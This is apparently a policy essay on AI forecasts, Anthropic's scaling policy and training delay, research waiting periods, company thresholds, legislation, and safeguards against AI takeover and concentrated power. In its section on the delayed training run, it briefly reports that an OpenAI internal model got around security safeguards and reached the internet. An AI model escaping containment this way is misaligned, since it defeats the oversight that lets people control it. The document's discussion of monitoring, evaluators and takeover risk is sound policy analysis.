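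The policy does not require Anthropic to stop at this point. The company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. It also plans to do more security research and test its models' goals more systematically. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

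Anthropic (2026) called version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when introducing it. The company had always been able to revise its commitments, but a leading author of that version accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have mistaken earlier versions for a promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

### The delayed training run and the waiting period

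On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next generation of models, by at least six weeks, to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. More than 100 staff, including some of the company's most senior capabilities leads, are moving to safety and security work. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

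Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, and he did not attribute it to the threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed training its most powerful models in September because one of its internal models had got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Six weeks is a large part of a lead that forecasters estimate at two months or less. But better protection for the weights could make the lead last longer, because the model would be harder for rivals to steal. The pause in releases also widens the gap between what Anthropic's staff can use and what everyone else can.

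Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei proposes that a federal law set the period at 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters.

A waiting period costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the delay is

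delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/r)

The table shows the result for three values of *r*. The last column gives the largest number of times a year that a new model could help build its successor if training took no time.

| Waiting period | Delay if r = 1.2 | Delay if r = 2 | Delay if r = 10 | Most rounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days | 13 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 54 days | 6 |
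| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 81 days | 4 |

The rule would therefore barely affect gradual progress but would slow an intelligence explosion considerably. Training time probably limits the loop more than a 14-day wait would, but a 90-day wait could become the main limit. The rule's effect depends heavily on which models count as advancing the frontier, since a narrow definition could let a company make many small improvements without ever triggering the wait.

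Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the company's earlier call for a pause as a business strategy, partly because it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the leading company set the pace.

Delaying a training run slows the company down, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay alone. But investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company told investors it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

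### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for automated research, but they set them at different levels. The table uses the versions they published in 2025.

| Company | Threshold based on the speed of progress | Threshold based on what AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast as it would be without a major contribution from AI | One model could replace the company's whole research staff |
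| OpenAI, "Critical" level | An improvement worth a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | An AI research scientist better than any human |
| Google | Progress substantially faster than in the past, for example twice the rate of 2020–2024 | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, which a model reaches when it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, they could still report different things, because Anthropic would be past its threshold while OpenAI would be below its "Critical" level.

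OpenAI has a stricter response at that level and says it would halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards. Google reviews the safety case before using such a model widely inside the company. Each company judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold, and none of these thresholds refers to how few people would control the resulting AI.

State law makes the thresholds partly enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on computing in 13 minutes. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

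### Proposals to slow or share development

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, goes much further. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation written as a story, though the project intends the plan's effects as predictions. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

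Concentration of power is a central concern of the plan. It forecasts smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and does not forecast much of a lead for the winner of the race. It still says a tiny group, or even one person, could control the world's only superintelligent AI for some months and use it to take over. Public research would prevent this by removing the leader's secrets. But it would also give the same methods to anyone running a hidden project, so the plan depends heavily on inspectors finding large stocks of chips.

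The timing is also a problem. The group's own November forecast is that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown, about two years before the deal in the story. The group chose one timeline because a story needs one, and it would like governments to act sooner.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer and that safety work needed time to keep up. His main disagreement with Plan A is about China. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, whereas Plan A makes China a partner that can see all American research.

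Amodei's second essay proposes a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a slower pace of frontier development. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Under their proposal, the limits would change over time and developers would share safety standards.

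International calls have been less specific. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks that includes independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Even if countries met that deadline, the agreement would come in late 2027, and governments would still have to put it into practice.

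Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common risk limits. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. A company outside the agreement could therefore keep developing AI while the signatories held back.

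Companies that try to slow down together face a legal obstacle. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Competition law exists partly to stop a few companies from gaining too much power, but here it could discourage them from limiting a dangerous race. A law that imposed the same pace on everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

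### Safeguards against concentrated power

Several of these proposals would make it harder for a few people to misuse AI, even though most were meant to prevent accidents, cyberattacks or bioweapons. Evaluators with the same access as employees could notice a secret project or a hidden loyalty. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. How well evaluators protect the public depends on whom they may tell about their findings. METR, for example, had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its public assessment.

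Anthropic has also proposed a broader US framework, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that publishing safety practices is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the details. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. The framework would also protect whistleblowers and include the authority to block risky models.

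The power to block a model would also give officials leverage over every AI developer, so independent courts and state governments would matter more. Amodei wants a federal law to be mostly a minimum standard that states can exceed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with this and with Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the law.

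Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to check the company's leaders. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. But Mowshowitz found in the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it is a weaker check when employees side with the company's leaders.

In a 2025 report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed safeguards specifically against coups. They want developers to prohibit their AI from helping with a coup, outsiders to inspect models for hidden loyalties, and several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems. Sharing access conflicts with keeping dangerous models inside the company. A possible compromise is to give courts, legislators and auditors secure access without publishing the weights.

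### What binds anyone, and when?

Few of these efforts combine an early timeline with rules that somebody can enforce.

| Case | Timeline | Does it address concentrated power? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's scenarios | Fast or gradual progress | Yes, as one of two main questions | No |
| appliedAI Institute's projections | Three speeds over 36 months | Mainly as dependence on foreign suppliers | No |
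| British scenarios | Different levels of AI by 2030 | Yes, through ownership and access | No |
| OECD scenarios | Four speeds up to 2030 | Not as a main variable | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Slow, steady or fast progress up to 2030 | Only indirectly in the second edition | No |
| Anthropic's threshold | Doubled pace, observed or expected | No | Partly, through SB 53 |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Acceleration already under way | Indirectly, by slowing the leader | Only if Congress acts |
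| *AI 2040* | Smarter-than-human AI in one to ten years | Yes, as a central aim | No |
| UN call | Agreement by November 2027 | Indirectly, through independent oversight | No |
| Paris Call | No deadlines | Indirectly, through outside testing | No |

A new Congress takes office in January 2027, but even a law passed quickly could come too late if the earliest forecasts are right. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would have six months to hire an independent evaluator after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect in July 2027, the developer could wait until January 2028, which is after the AI Futures Project's likely date for a SAR. If full automation instead arrived in 2040, Erdil's median forecast, the law would have been in effect for more than a decade by then.

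The EU has postponed its AI Act's special duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that police use to assess evidence. An amendment in July moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay does little to help a company automate its own research, which these duties were not designed to control. It matters more for the slower routes to concentrated power, because employers and officials can use AI on workers and citizens for longer before the extra checks apply.

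## How should policy be made when forecasts disagree?

A government that waits for proof of fast AI progress may have no time left to act on it, but acting on a wrong forecast wastes money, restricts people for no good reason and loses trust that the government may need later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments will probably have to make some of these decisions before forecasters agree. But many measures make sense under a wide range of forecasts, so governments don't always have to decide who is right.

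### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit now and averts a loss of 20 units if fast progress comes by 2030. If progress is slow, the measure achieves nothing. With *p* as the probability of fast progress, the measure pays if

20 × p > 1

which means at any probability above 5%. These numbers are invented, but real forecasts show how the rule works. Ege Erdil puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If that is the danger, both should support the measure.

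Suppose the government can cancel the measure once it sees that progress is slow, and get back 0.6 of the 1 unit. The measure then costs only 0.4 in the slow case, and the break-even probability falls to about 2%.

It also changes if the government can wait until it knows how fast progress is, then adopt the measure for 3 units. If the warning always comes in time, waiting costs 3 × *p* on average, so acting now is better only if *p* is above 33%. If the warning comes too late half the time, waiting costs

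(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 20) × p = 11.5 × p

and the break-even probability is about 9%.

The measure might also do harm if progress is slow, for example by keeping useful AI out of hospitals. If that harm is 5 units, the measure is worth adopting only when 20 × *p* exceeds 1 + 5 × (1 − *p*), which means the probability of fast progress must be above 24%.

| Version of the measure | Act now if *p* is above | Erdil (10–20%) | Kokotajlo (above 50%) |
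|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5% | Act | Act |
| Government can cancel and recover 0.6 | 2% | Act | Act |
| Can adopt later for 3, warning always in time | 33% | Wait | Act |
| Can adopt later for 3, warning in time half the time | 9% | Act | Act |
| Does harm of 2 if progress is slow | 14% | Unclear | Act |
| Does harm of 5 if progress is slow | 24% | Do not act | Act |

A government can often redesign a measure instead of deciding which forecast is right. An expiry date makes a law easier to reverse, and a good warning system makes it safer to wait. If *p* is 20%, the loss from acting now is 1 unit and the average loss from waiting with a reliable warning is 0.6, so the warning system is worth up to 0.4 units.

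### What the calculation leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of cost-benefit analysis in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI risk has no comparable record and no precise model. Estimates are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

A break-even calculation avoids part of this problem, because the government only has to judge whether the probability is above 5%. But the 20 units the measure is supposed to avert are also a guess. If it works only one time in four, it averts 5 units on average and the break-even probability rises to 20%, the top of Erdil's range.

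Very large losses create the opposite problem. If the measure prevents a loss of 20,000 units, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.005%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, warns that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution. The harms of acting too early are also easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

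Narayanan and Kapoor add that some drawbacks of a policy are hard to quantify. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a licence requirement needs a much stronger justification than spending on defences, even if both cost the same.

### Preparing mainly for early dates

Some people would plan mainly for the earliest plausible dates, even if later ones are more likely. Few people are working on plans for 2027, and the risk that AI itself takes control is probably higher if progress is that fast. Suppose fast progress has a 25% chance of coming by 2029 and a 75% chance of coming later, but a year of work does three times as much good in the early case. The two cases then deserve equal effort, since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1.

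Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates give people more time to raise money, train researchers and learn what works. The note estimates that, if AI does not take control, the future would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely with the earlier date. It also estimates that the 2035 future would be 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence by 2045.

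Reducing the risk of AI takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly have that much more effect in the 2027 case, but that funders should give more weight to later dates because new projects take time to put money to use.

The note favours directing efforts to prevent AI-enabled coups at futures where advanced AI is at least ten years away. People are more likely to keep control of AI in those futures, so it matters more which people have power. This argument is weaker for safeguards that have to exist before the technology does. A legislature can much more easily ban military AI that obeys one leader before that leader has it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that some opportunities close early, so people can't leave every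 problem for more capable AI to solve.

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends planning for the whole range of dates. On his forecast, a book about AI has a one in five chance of appearing too late but keeps 80% of its expected value. One reader replied that most people should still focus on early dates, because work for early dates usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while plans for later dates are less useful if AI arrives early. A country can plan for both by giving different teams different dates. Mowshowitz would reject any single plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

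### Measures that are useful at any speed

Other measures are worth taking whether AI research is automated in 2027 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor call some of them "no regret" policies, including duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Whistleblower protection, for example, helps employees safely report a secret project or a hidden loyalty.

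*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) applies the same idea to government's own use of AI. It recommends treating different kinds of risk differently, changing how public organisations work, and writing rules that still make sense in several possible futures. For the distribution of power, the most useful such rules would specify who may give orders to AI in ministries, since officials could start to rely on it even if progress is slow.

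Some of these measures also improve later decisions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that careful policy can produce the evidence that later policy needs. A well-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. If the law required incidents to be reported, governments would learn of more of them and be more likely to get a warning in time.

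But a measure that would be useful however fast AI advances may not be ready in time if progress is fast. The RAND report acknowledges that many preparations would come too late on the shortest timelines. Governments can wait for job losses before paying out more support, for example, but they need years to pass the laws and build the systems that deliver it. Even improved security has a drawback, since it also protects the leader's advantage. None of these measures stops a company from building a dangerous system.

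### Triggers agreed in advance

A government can also decide now what it will do if certain evidence appears. RAND suggests two signs that should make planners drop the assumption of slow progress. One is AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the other is AI that does more than half of AI research.

RAND would give each policy a trigger that suits it. Security measures should depend on what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for workers can depend on wages and jobs. But employment figures would be a poor trigger for limits on an AI company, because they can stay normal while the company automates its research.

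A trigger has to leave enough time to respond:

trigger level = dangerous level − pace × response time

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 200 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the government needs a year to respond. If progress runs at 15 points a year, the trigger for responding should be 185. At 30 points a year, it should be 170, only slightly above the 167 or so that the best models were on course to reach by the end of 2026. If the government sets the trigger at 185 and progress then speeds up tenfold, to 150 points a year, the last 15 points take about five weeks. Setting a trigger therefore requires a forecast of how fast AI could improve after reaching it, even though it doesn't require a forecast of the date.

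The RAND report favors triggers that start a policy review over triggers that work automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were expected to remain difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically. Experts find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and they disagree about what it means once AI reaches it.

A review avoids a bad automatic response but brings back the delay the trigger was supposed to remove. A reasonable compromise is to make small, temporary steps automatic, such as an inspection or a short pause, and leave larger ones to a vote. Someone independent also has to measure whether AI has reached the threshold, since companies have commercial reasons not to share their data.

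### General resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its cause. Examples from their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute include screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewarding experts who report weaknesses in software. They also want to protect the free press and fair labour markets. Protecting these would make power harder to concentrate even if there is no intelligence explosion.

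They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Since open models are only months behind the best closed ones, they argue that restrictions can delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most, and that governments should use that time to strengthen their defences. Their comparison with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, understates how much AI depends on advanced chips. But the cost of a given AI capability falls so quickly that controlling chips can delay access to it only temporarily.

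A few months matter much more in an intelligence explosion than at today's pace. Resilience also protects better against many small attackers than against one company or government whose AI is far stronger than everyone else's. Governments have neglected resilience so far, which Kapoor and Narayanan blame on the number of agencies that would have to cooperate and the laws and budgets they need, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

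Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some policies whose value depends on the forecast. Open models, more competition and several competing regulators would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Governments can reorganize regulators later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

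| Approach | What forecasts have to supply | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare mainly for early dates | The probability of early dates, and how much more effort achieves then | Progress is slow and the preparations do harm |
| Measures useful at any speed | Very little, beyond a check that they do no harm in any likely future | AI becomes dangerous before they are ready |
| Triggers agreed in advance | The pace of progress after the trigger | Progress suddenly speeds up, or nobody can measure it |
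| General resilience | Which kinds of harm are likely, but not when | One developer is far ahead of all defenders |

### Can a forecast cause the race it predicts?

AI forecasts affect investment, careers and government plans, so they can help bring about what they predict. RAND's example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies used it as a schedule because they expected their rivals to keep to it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, a government that expects a rival to automate AI research in 2027 has a reason to hurry, which makes automation in 2027 more likely.

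Keeping forecasts secret would not solve this, since companies and intelligence agencies would still make their own. Shared forecast dates can also help people coordinate safety work. RAND recommends forecasts that compare policies, such as a race and an agreed slowdown. This would fit Amodei's view that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do. Still, a leader who sees that a slowdown would make both countries safer may race anyway if the other side seems likely to cheat.

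A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a warning leads to a successful slowdown, critics can call the warning a false alarm, and the next one will be less persuasive.

### Do the forecasts serve the companies?

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan for a federal law "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would add 0.025% to the $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends on computing, but 10% to the costs of a start-up that spends $100 million a year.

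Others made similar objections in September. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the large companies want to stop competing with each other and be protected from China. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses them of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

A company's forecast can be correct even if the company profits from it, so the profit motive is a reason to look for independent evidence. Independent forecasters such as Kokotajlo also expect fast progress, although much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic. A law could exempt small developers, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because users can download them and remove the safeguards. An exemption based only on company size would miss that danger.

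*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) responds to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors by pointing out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, which an evaluator like METR cannot do. The risk of regulatory capture is therefore a good argument against voluntary rules and rules that companies write themselves, but not against all regulation.

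### When safety measures concentrate power

The hardest conflict is between preventing dangerous AI and preventing concentrated power. If there are fewer developers, they are easier to monitor, but each one has more power, and so does whoever controls them.

| Measure | Effect on the risk from unsafe or misused AI | Effect on the risk that a few people take control |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers | Lower, if officials can judge safety well | Higher, with fewer companies and more power for officials |
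| A single national project | Lower, with no domestic race and fewer sites to protect | Much higher, with one chain of command |
| Open model weights | Higher, because anyone can remove the safeguards | Lower, because more people have access |
| Independent evaluators and protected whistleblowers | Lower | Lower |

Two people who agree about when superintelligence will arrive can still disagree about whether to support a single national AI project, because they estimate the risk of AI takeover differently. Suppose the project cuts that risk by two-fifths but adds 5 percentage points to the risk that a human leader seizes power. Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 10% expects it to fall by 4 points, so the project makes the total risk worse. Someone who puts it at 20% expects it to fall by 8 points and should support the project.

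Kapoor and Narayanan warn that licensing could expand step by step. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, officials might have to restrict open models, then public access to closed ones, and perhaps where researchers may work. They ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. American controls on encryption software in the 1990s are a partly reassuring precedent, since the courts and the executive branch eventually reversed them. But the reversal depended on courts being able to overrule officials, and a government with sole control of the best AI might be harder to overrule.

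Lawmakers can reduce the conflict without removing it. A licensing law can set public criteria, allow appeals to an independent court and expire unless the legislature renews it. A national project can give courts and legislators access to its models too.

The AI Futures Project proposes testing such plans with what it calls "scenario scrutiny". Supporters of a policy try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds without relying on unlikely events. The project thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test. Supporters of a licensing law could include in their story a president who wants to use the law against a company that backs the opposition.
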